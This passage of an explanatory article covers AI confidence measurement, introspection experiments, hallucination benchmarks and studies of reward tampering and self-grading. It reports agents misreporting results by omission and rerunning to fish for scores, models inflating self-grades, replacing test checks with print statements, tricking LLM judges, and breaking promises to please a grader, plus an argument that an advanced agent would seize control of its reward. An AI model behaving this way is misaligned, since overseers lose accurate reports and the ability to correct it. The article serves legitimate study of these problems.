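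One way around this is to have the model answer many times and count how often the answers agree in substance. Another is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability it assigns to the word "True". Kadavath and colleagues tested the second method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) and found encouraging calibration in the larger models of the time.

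When a model states its confidence as a percentage, it generates that number as text, and the number need not match its token probabilities. A model may write "95%" mainly because people often do. Training with a scoring rule can bring the stated number closer to the real success rate, as the RLCR experiments showed.

A probe trained on answers already marked right or wrong finds whatever in the model's internal activity predicts correctness, which may not be a belief about the answer. If the model usually gets questions about obscure statutes wrong, a probe can score well by detecting that a question is about one.

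A model's claim to have finished a task doesn't include a probability of success. Readers can infer at most that the model's confidence passed some unknown threshold, and the claim may not have depended on confidence.

So for one bug repair, a designer might find that 60 of 100 attempts agree, the model's stated confidence is 95%, a probe gives 0.45, and the closing message contains a claim of success. Under the objective U(c) = c, the reward for the same work could be anything from 0.45 to 1, depending on which of these the designer uses as c.

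### Can a model detect its own internal states?

A model's stated confidence would be more informative if the model had some access to its own internal state when it wrote the number. Conversation can't show whether it does, because a model trained on human writing can produce a convincing account of its inner states with or without access to them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) avoids this problem by putting a known state into the model. The experimenter finds the pattern of activity that represents some concept, such as bread, adds that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asks whether the model notices an injected thought. In control trials, the experimenter asks the same question without injecting anything.

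*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected injections about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. Less sophisticated models did much worse, according to Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, and Lindsey told Transformer that the ability had appeared without any training for it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) notes that detection was best when the injection was made about two thirds of the way through the network's layers.

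These rates make a "yes" informative and a "no" nearly worthless. If half the trials contain an injection, a "yes" makes one almost certain, but a "no" only lowers its probability from 0.5 to

```
(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44
```

Even the "yes" depends on the false alarm rate being very close to zero. If someone used such a model to watch for tampering that occurs once in 100 cases, and the true false alarm rate was 1%, only about 17% of its alarms would be real. A 1% rate is also easy to miss, since 100 control trials would show no false alarms about 37% of the time.

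Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect in models that anyone can download. *Latent Introspection* found signs of it in Qwen-32B and two larger models by looking at the probabilities behind an answer as well as the answer itself. This can reveal a weak effect, such as when an injection raises the probability of "yes" from 0.01 to 0.1 but the model still answers "no" every time. In all three models the signal faded in the final layers, so the network contained more information about the injection than reached the output.

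Extra training greatly strengthens the effect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Rivera and Africa (2026) used light further training to raise detection to as much as 95.5%. Their model also named the concept 71.2% of the time when the concept had not appeared in training, and it raised no false alarms. *Mechanisms* takes this as support for its view that models have more introspective ability than they show by default. The result also fits the explanation in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that further training may install a special mechanism for the task instead of revealing a general capacity that was already there.

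Injecting a concept into a model might only make it more inclined to say "yes" to any question, including whether it detects an injection. Researchers therefore need control questions with an obvious answer, such as whether the model believes that 1 + 1 = 3. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that models can notice that something is odd without being able to identify the concept, and then often guess a common one. *Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that the detection is accurate but asks whether the model represents its own state as a state. The model might just be sensitive to irregularity and report that, much as people can tell that a sentence reads strangely without observing their own minds.

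*Latent Introspection* also cites evidence for the second possibility. Some models could detect injections but couldn't reliably tell them from matched changes to the text they were reading. A model with real access to its activity should be able to tell the difference, so these models may only be detecting that something is unusual. That ability would be of little use for reading a credence. A credence of 0.4 that a bug repair worked isn't unusual, and the model would have to distinguish it from 0.6.

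Lindsey's other experiments pose more of a problem for rewarding beliefs. Models showed some ability to recall earlier internal representations and tell them apart from the text they had read. They could also change their internal activity when told to think about a concept or offered an incentive to do so. Lindsey describes all these abilities as highly unreliable. But a designer who rewards a model according to a probe gives it a similar incentive, and better control over its internal states would help the model raise the probe's reading without doing the task.

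### How often models answer when they don't know

A cruder test of self-knowledge is whether a model declines the questions it would get wrong. AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, asks hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain the method. The model has no search tools, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong. A second model then marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of each, the hallucination rate is

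```
hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
```

The denominator leaves out the correct answers, so a rate of 59% means that a model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it did not get right, and a partial answer or none to the rest. It does not mean that 59% of the model's answers were wrong.

The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

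| Model and effort setting | Month in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | November | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | October | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | October | 4% |

All six were tested on version 1.1, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes as 3,000 private questions, each asked once. The first version had 6,000 questions. The firm has since removed the easiest questions and the public ones and rewritten others, so scores from 2025, such as 81% for GPT-5 at high effort, are not directly comparable.

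Hallucination rates leave out correct answers, so a user also needs to know how often each model is right. Carbon got 58% of questions right and Argon 48%. Artificial Analysis also publishes an index, which is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Opus 5.5 has an index of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, which together imply that it got about 65% right.

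| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Right, as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 96% |

Of the three models, Opus 5.5 gets the most questions right and also the most wrong. Argon gets 17 fewer right, but it is the better model to ask if a wrong answer does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a right answer does good. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, so it must have got at least as many questions right as Opus 5.5, which means it got no more than about 21 in every 100 wrong.

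The rise in hallucination rate from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't necessarily mean that the newer model gives more wrong answers. If the newer model knows more, it has fewer questions left to fail on. A model that went from 60 right answers to 66 in every 100 questions while its rate rose from 50% to 59% would still give about 20 wrong answers. But the newer model did decline a smaller share of the questions it couldn't get right, even though it scored five points higher on the firm's overall index of intelligence. Jackson and colleagues had already found in 2025 that general intelligence is a poor guide to how often a model declines such questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, got only 16% of the questions right but had a hallucination rate of 26%.

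The hallucination rate doesn't quite show that GPT-6.2 Astra is a poor judge of its own knowledge and Argon a good one, because a perfectly calibrated model can score either 0% or 100%. Suppose such a model has a credence of 0.6 in each of 100 answers. On the index, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining scores zero, so answering is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. The model therefore answers everything, gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and has a hallucination rate of 40/40, or 100%. If it had instead been certain of 60 answers and had no idea about the other 40, with calibration still perfect, it would have declined those 40 and scored 0%.

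A model can also reach 0% by never answering. Jackson and colleagues point out that such a model would have ranked fourth on the index among the 36 they tested, though none of the 36 came close to never answering. The Brier score had the same weakness when it was a model's only reward.

The hallucination rate therefore mostly measures how readily a model guesses. GPT-6.2 Astra may be unable to identify which of its answers are guesses, or it may be able to identify them and give them anyway. Finding out would require collecting a confidence score for each answer and checking whether the wrong answers had lower scores.

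### Agents that overstate their results

When a model works as an agent for hours or days, its user often sees only the final report. The research group Epoch AI examined the work behind such reports when it tested whether AI could carry out a research project alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the results. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing method. The researchers compared the models' results with those of a technique from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

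Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers allowed for its slower training. It seems to have done this by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's write-up reported an improvement that its technique did not produce.

Both models inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs. Results vary by chance from run to run, so if the typical variation is one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will look about 1.5 points better than the method is. Fable 5 wrote in its work log that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, while Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described in detail mechanisms that did very little, and barely acknowledged the existing work those mechanisms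 were based on.

Newer models, whose training data probably included the human-written paper, had a different problem with giving credit. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of the published technique but didn't mention the technique in its account. It was plainly familiar with the technique, because it had searched the code it was given for the technique's abbreviation.

Little in these write-ups was directly untrue. They misled by omission, which a test that only checks each sentence for accuracy would miss. Any reward based on an agent's own report has this problem, because a report can be correct in every statement and still make a reader far too confident that the agent succeeded.

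EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* describes a larger test from December 2026. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories assessed 135 papers by nine AI agents and found integrity defects in 114 of them, or 84%. Only three of the agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review. These figures don't show how many of the defects the agents knew about.

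### Telling error from misreporting

A calibration score can't show whether an agent believes the confidence it reports. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence in each of 100 repairs, and 60 of them work. It may have had a credence of 0.9 each time and been overconfident. Or it may have had a credence of 0.6, which was exactly right, and reported 90% because confident reports earn more reward. Both cases produce the same reports and results, and therefore the same score, but the agent needs better judgment only in the first case.

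Misreporting also goes unnoticed when the result is good. The second agent exaggerated all 100 times, but a user who checks only the results will complain about just the 40 failures.

Epoch AI compared the write-ups with the transcripts, the running records of what the models wrote and did as they worked. The transcripts showed that both models recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores and went ahead anyway, so they weren't simply unaware of the problem. Owen and Bye still think it's unclear how far the behavior was intentional cheating, real confusion or incoherence, and a model may lose track of something it noted earlier in a long task. A transcript that mentions a problem is evidence that the model noticed it, but a model may also have doubts that it doesn't write down.

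An experimenter can get firmer evidence by controlling what the agent sees. Suppose two groups of identical repairs all fail a certain test, and the agent is shown the failure in one group but has no way to see it in the other. If it claims success in 30% of the hidden cases and 2% of the visible ones, most of its false claims come from missing information. If it instead claims success in 28% of the visible cases, missing information can't be the main cause. The agent might still have overlooked the visible failure, so the experimenter should also ask it, in a separate conversation with the same record, whether the test passed. An agent that answers correctly but still reports success had the information it needed.

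Another way to test whether an agent states its actual credence is to change the stakes. Its credence that a repair worked shouldn't depend on who will read the report. If it states 90% when it expects praise for finished work and 55% when it expects a penalty for false confidence, at least one of those numbers isn't its credence. This comparison alone can't identify which, but the repairs' success rate can help. If about 55% of them work, 55% is more likely to be its credence.

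If a probe reads 0.3 while the agent writes 90%, the agent could be misreporting its belief, but the probe could equally be bad. For instance, it may have learned to recognise difficult repairs in general, without picking up the result of the test the agent has just run. The gap would count as evidence of misreporting only if the probe's reading changed when the agent saw the test fail and stayed the same when only the reward for a confident report changed.

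## Do trained agents exploit a success signal they can set themselves?

An agent has a reason to overstate its success whenever doing so raises its reward. Africa and Ting tested the simplest case, in which the agent's statement of its success is the reward. Their language models wrote an answer, graded it from 0 to 1, and received that grade as their reward. The models could get the maximum reward by writing down a 1, without a delusion box or a forged delivery record.

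### A free signal beats honest work

Africa and Ting begin with a short proof, which makes three assumptions. One act, the wireheading act, always produces the maximum reward of 1. No honest act earns more than r on average, where r is below 1. The agent can also perform the wireheading act at any time. If the agent multiplies the value of each further step by γ, then

```
wirehead at every step:                  1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1 / (1 − γ)
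work honestly once, then do the best:    at most r + γ / (1 − γ)
difference:                              at least 1 − r
```

The second line gives an upper bound on the return from honest work, since it assumes that the agent gets the maximum reward at every later step. Wireheading still returns at least 1 − r more, however much the agent values future reward. For a parcel robot whose honest deliveries succeed 80% of the time, each honest attempt returns at least 0.2 less than wireheading.

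A self-grading model chooses both an answer and a grade. If the grade is 1, a good answer and a nonsensical one earn the same reward. The proof therefore predicts that grades will rise to 1, but not what will happen to the answers.

### Paying models their own grades

To find out, Africa and Ting trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions.

| Condition | Model grades itself | Reward |
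|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Outside score |
| Honest | Yes | Outside score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompt, so any difference between them comes from how the grade affected the reward. The tasks were judging whether a film review was positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news story in one sentence. Training used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that received more reward than its recent average. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

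The clearest result came from Llama's summaries. In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with 0.20 in the Control condition. Accuracy here is a ROUGE score, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, not the share of summaries that were right.

Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. So rewarding the model with its own grade added about 0.37, and the other 0.55 appeared without that reward. Some of the 0.55 may not be overconfidence, because even a good summary can share few words with the reference. The Honest condition also didn't reward accurate grades, as a proper scoring rule would have. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation in the Honest condition was close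 to zero or negative.

In the Selfgrade condition, inflation was much higher for summaries than for film reviews, where it was about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that an ambiguous task makes the guaranteed reward more attractive early in training. A simpler explanation may be that if the grades are close to 1 on every task, inflation is close to 1 minus accuracy, so it is highest on the task with the lowest accuracy.

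Llama's fall in accuracy was probably drift, since the reward didn't favor bad summaries. Training made whatever text came before a high grade more likely, and nothing corrected the model when the text got worse. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, likely because it could already do single-digit arithmetic and training didn't discourage correct answers. Africa and Ting suggest instead that more capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward that add together, but a correct sum earned nothing in this condition.

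The experiment shows that an ordinary training algorithm will find an exploit this easy, but not that a model would look for one, since the researchers asked for a number and used that number as the reward. Both models are small by current standards, and the researchers don't state how many times they repeated each run. Separating the grade from the reward removed most of the problem on the clear tasks, but Africa and Ting doubt that this will always be enough. A model that understands its situation might inflate its grades because people use them to decide whether to deploy it.

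### A satisfaction signal with a limit

If the problem is that a false signal gives too much reward, a designer might limit that reward. Metoyer (2026) tested this in *Satisfied, Not Solving* with a reward modelled on hunger, in which needs build up and the agent is rewarded for relieving them.

The agents moved around small grid worlds. In DoorKey they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. KeyCorridor was a similar task that ended with picking up a ball. Each agent had three needs, to explore, to grasp and to open, which all started at 0.5 and grew a little with every step. Seeing a new view slightly reduced the first need, picking up the key relieved the second, and opening the door relieved the third. The satisfaction reward was the fall in a total called the drive:

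```
drive D = explore² + grasp² + open²
reward  = D before the step − D after the step
```

At the start, D = 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The rewards over an episode add up to

```
(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + ... + (Dₙ₋₁ − Dₙ) = D₀ − Dₙ
```

D can't be negative, so the total can't exceed 0.75. Metoyer then gave some agents a reset action that set all three needs to 0. Using it at the start of an episode earns 0.75. But if the needs grow by 1/160 per step and the agent then does nothing for 80 steps, they climb back to 0.5 and the agent loses the same 0.75 in small negative rewards. Another reset only recovers that loss, so the total can't exceed 0.75 however often the agent uses the action.

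Reaching the goal earned a separate reward of nearly 1 if the agent was quick. The shortest solution in DoorKey typically took 17 steps. An agent that reset its needs once and then followed that route would earn about 1.7 before discounting, while one that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each world, and in every one some route to the goal earned more than that maximum. Where the reset was available, the best plan was to use it once or twice and still complete the task.

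With the reset action, the trained agents learned DoorKey in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In KeyCorridor they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20. A run counted as a success if the agent completed the task in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training.

Here are the DoorKey results for one setting, including runs in which each press carried a cost.

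| Reward | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Task only | 11 |
| Task and satisfaction, no reset | 20 |
| Free reset | 1 |
| Reset costs 0.01 | 3 |
| Reset costs 0.1 | 20 |
| Reset costs 1 | 20 |

The satisfaction signal helped a great deal when the agent could raise it only by acting in the world. Once the agent could also reset its needs, it did worse with the signal than without it.

### Why the agents failed

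These agents chose among the seven available actions almost at random. In the setting shown in the table, they used the free reset on about 6% of steps, less than the 14% expected by chance, so they weren't using it as often as they could, the way Olds's rat pressed its lever. They usually picked up the key but rarely opened the door. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, they collected 93–96% of the maximum satisfaction reward. Their total discounted return was about 0.7, though plans worth at least 1.46 were available.

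Metoyer suggests an explanation but didn't test it. An agent that acts at random presses the reset about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, which would keep its needs low and earn it most of the 0.75 before it has learned anything. The frequent small rewards and losses could then mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. The training logs are consistent with this explanation. In 79 of the 80 runs, the agent reached the goal at least once, typically very early. Of the 77 runs that reached it and later failed, only 7 had begun to learn to reach it reliably.

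The effect of the penalty also fits. At 0.01 per press, 91 random presses reduce the reward by 0.91, but at 0.1 they reduce it by 9.1, which gives the learning algorithm a much stronger signal to reduce pressing. Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep pressing at a penalty of 0.1 and succeed in only about 3 of 20 runs. They succeeded in all 20, although they learned more slowly than agents with no reset. Metoyer tried no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the level at which task performance recovers is unknown.

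The penalty is a limited remedy because the designer has to detect each press to penalize it, and a designer who can do that could often remove the button instead.

The study used one algorithm, PPO, with nearly the same settings throughout. Metoyer didn't test whether changing the setting that encourages random behavior would prevent the failure. After the experiments had finished, Metoyer calculated that solving was the best plan. That calculation assumes an agent that can see the whole grid, but the trained agents saw only a small area in front of them.

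### Flawed objectives and failed learning

In both experiments, the agents ended with a high success signal and little success, but for different reasons. Llama earned nearly the maximum reward. A better learner would have done the same thing sooner, so the only real remedy is to change what the reward depends on. Metoyer's agents earned less than half the reward they could have, and a better learner would have completed the task. The reward needed no correction, and a better training method might have been enough.

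A designer can often tell these cases apart by working out what an honest plan would have earned under the same reward. Learning failed if the honest plan would have earned more than the agent did, but if it would have earned less, the agent learned the behavior the reward favored.

Çağatan and Zhao provide another case of a flawed objective. They trained Qwen2.5 models on a grid where a short route carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. A hidden score counts the penalty whether or not the supervisor is there. Before training, the models did badly on both the observed reward and the hidden score, with no gap between them. After training, two of three runs of the 7-billion-parameter model had an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut but didn't prevent it. As Metoyer notes, the shortcut also scores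 higher on the reward the models were trained on, so better learning wouldn't have removed it.

### Does the agent want the reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is an event during training that strengthens whatever thoughts and habits came before it. He argued that this doesn't automatically make the agent want reward. By the same reasoning, we shouldn't assume that Llama wants high grades.

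His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is attending to the rubbish and the bin at the time, so the button strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and put it away. Later the robot learns what the button does. Turner argues that it would leave the button alone if it understood that pressing it would train it to press buttons and stop clearing rubbish, which is what it has come to care about. Tomasik's sophisticated agents refused to rewrite their code for a similar reason.

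Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects equally for everything that accompanies reward. If the bin is the only red object in the room, training selects for reaching red objects too. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't make that their main goal.

Turner concedes that AIXI, the ideal agent described earlier, maximises reward by definition. He also grants that some people seem to care about pleasure for its own sake, and he expects trained agents to have some weaker interest in reward. He accepts that a robot that happened to press the button early in training would learn to press it again, so he advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands what the button does. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports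 a broader objection from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner limits his claim to a family of methods that includes REINFORCE and PPO.

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne reach nearly the opposite conclusion about advanced agents. Their agent receives messages about its goal, such as rewards, and has to work out what they refer to. Cohen and Hutter illustrate the problem in an article for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. A magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 indicating how good the world is, and a camera relays this number to the agent as its reward. Every past reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera recorded, so the agent can't tell from experience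 which of them determines its reward.

A curious agent can test whether its reward depends on the box's display or on what the camera sees by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It then receives a reward of 1, whatever the box displays. This refutes the theory that reward depends on the box's display, so from then on the agent tries to control what the camera sees. Cohen and Hutter argue that it would never finish securing that control, since it could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids or people.

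The argument needs several assumptions, one of which is that the experiment is cheap. Suppose the agent earns 0.8 per step, the experiment costs it one step's reward, and it has only 1% credence that reward follows the camera. If that theory is true, the agent can earn 1 per step instead of 0.8. Over the next N steps, the expected gain is

```
0.01 × (1 − 0.8) × N = 0.002 × N
```

The agent gives up 0.8 in reward to run the experiment, which is worthwhile only if N, the number of steps it plans ahead, is more than 400. An agent that plans only 100 steps ahead wouldn't run it, which is why Cohen and colleagues consider short planning horizons as a possible defence.

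Another assumption is that the agent has no strong bias against theories about the physical source of its reward. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen accepts that an agent that has only ever played chess might have such a bias, because a world that is just a chess board is much simpler than one containing a computer that runs the game. He expects agents that do useful work in the real world not to have it.

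In the essay, Cohen also responds to Turner's side. He agrees that an agent could become superb at chess by trying to win, without thinking about reward. But suppose an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to find out what produces reward in each game and then pursue it. Cohen concludes that an agent that does well across many environments must be able to seek reward deliberately, and would discover that doing so works elsewhere too. He also rejects the comparison with people, because human desires come from instinct as well as reinforcement.

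This reply seems weakest where it generalises from one game to everything else. A person can work out the scoring rules of an unfamiliar game and play for points without wanting to edit the score in the console's memory. Turner's rubbish robot example has a different weakness. The robot forms its goals before it has any idea what reward is, whereas a language model has read about reward, graders and reinforcement learning before its reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen its thoughts about reward. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case.

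### What the experiments can settle

Africa and Ting used REINFORCE and Metoyer used PPO, so Turner's claim applies to both studies. The results don't refute it, because in both studies the agent could set its own signal from the first step of training, and Turner says that an agent that stumbles on such a signal early will learn to use it. The results also don't confirm Cohen's argument, since neither experiment involved an agent forming theories about where its reward came from.

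A more informative experiment would train an agent on a task with no access to the signal, then let it learn that it can now set the signal itself, and record its first choice before any further training. Turner's view predicts that an agent with a well-established goal will usually decline to set the signal, while Cohen's predicts that an advanced agent that plans far enough ahead will at least try setting it.

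Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did something fairly close to this at Apollo Research and OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They changed what a language model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its work, and checked whether its behavior changed to match. To do this, they further trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set indicated that the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other reversed this. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

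The researchers did this with saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in arbitrary choices of coding style, such as whether to use double quotation marks, where later versions tended to side more with the grader against users and developers. A version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, trained to cheat on tests, was also much more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences. Its behavior shifted by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

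This counts against a strong reading of Turner's argument, in which beliefs about reward should have only a minor influence on a trained agent. It doesn't show that o3 valued reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might seek a grader's approval to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding modification, and their method can't distinguish the two motives. The models were also trying to please a grader, not to take control of it.

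### Language models with access to their own reward

In 2024, Denison and colleagues ran the best-known early test of whether language models would take control of their own reward. They trained models on a series of tasks that were easy to game, then gave them an opportunity to alter their reward. As Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) describe in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, some models went from simple gaming to direct tampering, and standard countermeasures didn't eliminate the tampering. However, the models tampered less than 1% of the time, and the sequence of tasks was artificial.

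Turner could reasonably take the low rate as support, but a low rate offers less protection if training continues while the model can still tamper. If a model tampers once in 1,000 attempts, a run of 10,000 attempts will include about ten cases, each earning an unusually high reward. An algorithm that reinforces behavior that earns more reward than average will make tampering more common.

In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a model learning to write code could also edit the function that tested it. It learned to replace the checks with print statements that could never fail. The researchers built this setting to study the behavior, and they note that real coding systems don't usually give a model such access. Restricting the model's permissions would be simpler than the method they were developing.

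Learning to cheat can also affect other behavior. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared two versions of OpenAI's o3-mini, one that learned to cheat a weak grader during training and one that was trained with a strong grader and did not learn to cheat. During training, the first became more likely to deceive people about its use of tools and to sabotage oversight, while the second became less likely to do either. Both versions still scored zero on the study's main test of misalignment.

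Most of the evidence from widely used models concerns reward hacking in general, not tampering with the success signal. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) notes that developers have reported reward hacking in their recent leading models. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence that models tend to tamper with the signal as "weakly plausible", which refers to the quality of the studies, not the probability of harm. They found two relevant studies with consistent results, but none showing that tampering emerges under natural conditions. Their review covers systems available up to the middle of 2025, so it provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

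A success signal is harder to protect when another language model does the grading. *Gradient Routing* describes earlier work in which models trained against such judges learned to cheat too subtly for the judge to notice, or to trick the judge by impersonating it. File permissions don't help because the judge has to read the model's answer to grade it.

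## What happens when a language model is trained on its own confidence?

A designer who can't trust or afford a judge might instead reward the model for being confident. The designer can calculate a confidence score from the model's token probabilities, without looking up the right answer.

Training a model on its own confidence is appealing because it doesn't require a separate way to check each answer, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics and programming, where software can compare an answer with a stored solution or run the code against tests. But every new problem needs its own solution or test, which is expensive if only experts can write it. Creative writing tasks and open-ended questions may have many good answers and no answer key. Even the calibration rewards discussed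 earlier can't be computed without knowing whether each answer was right.

Confidence could replace the key if models tend to be surer of right answers than wrong ones. Several research groups tried this in 2025.

### Entropy and self-certainty

Two of the most common measures start from the probability p(v) that the model gives to each token v in its vocabulary. If the vocabulary has V tokens, then

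```
entropy        = −(sum over v of p(v) × log₂ p(v))
self-certainty = −(1/V) × (sum over v of log₂(V × p(v)))
```

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely, so the reward is negative entropy. Self-certainty is 0 when all tokens are equally likely and grows as the probabilities become less even. Both rewards are averaged over the tokens in a response. Here are their values, in bits, for one token from a toy vocabulary of four.

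| Next-token probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.82, 0.06, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.97 | 1.12 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.14 | 1.84 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.24 | 2.99 |

The measures rank the two middle rows differently. The model is more confident in the second row according to entropy, because one token is well ahead of the rest, but more confident in the third according to self-certainty, because it has almost ruled out two tokens.

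### Sure of the words, unsure of the answer

Yang and colleagues point out that neither number is a credence that the answer is right. Suppose a model writes a 200-token solution and is unsure about only one token, where it is equally inclined to add or to multiply. That token has an entropy of 1 bit. If the other 199 have zero entropy, the average is 0.005 bits, which is close to a perfect score. But if only one of the two operations is right, the model's credence in its answer should be about 0.5.

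A model can also be confident that it has failed. If it writes "I couldn't solve this" and assigns high probability to each token, it gets a high confidence reward, while the objective U(c) = c would give it almost none. So a reward for token-level confidence is only loosely an epistemic-state objective. It depends on the model's predictions about its own next words, and tracks success only to the extent that fluent, predictable text correlates with correct answers.

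In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a model's confidence near the end of a response correlated with accuracy much more closely than its confidence near the beginning. But confidence in the tokens of the final answer alone predicted accuracy poorly. This is probably because once a model has written "12 × 7 =", it will be nearly certain of "84", whether or not multiplying was the right step.

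### Learning without the answers

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on the entropy reward, a method they call RENT. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to each question and makes the ones with above-average reward more likely. They also trained versions with a reward only for correct formatting, because models often lose marks by putting the answer in the wrong place. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

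| Test | Before | Format reward | Entropy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.6% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 42.3% | 45.8% | 51.8% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 11.0% | 15.6% | 27.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.1% | 33.8% | 36.5% |

The AIME set has only 30 questions, so the model went from about three right to about eight. On every test except GSM8K, training also used the test questions themselves, though without the answers. That suits someone who has a fixed set of questions to solve, but the gains are little evidence of how the model would do on new ones. GSM8K had separate training questions, and five of the six models gained only about one percentage point or less on it. The sixth, Mistral-7B, rose from 38.1% to 49.2%.

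Some of the improvement did not depend on rewarding confidence. When a coin toss decided each reward, the Qwen model's average over the five tests still rose from 50.2% to 52.8%, about a third of the gain it made with RENT.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used self-certainty instead and called their method Intuitor. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition problems and compared it with a copy that learned from the correct answers.

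| Test | Before | Correct answers | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval-O (reasoning about code) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

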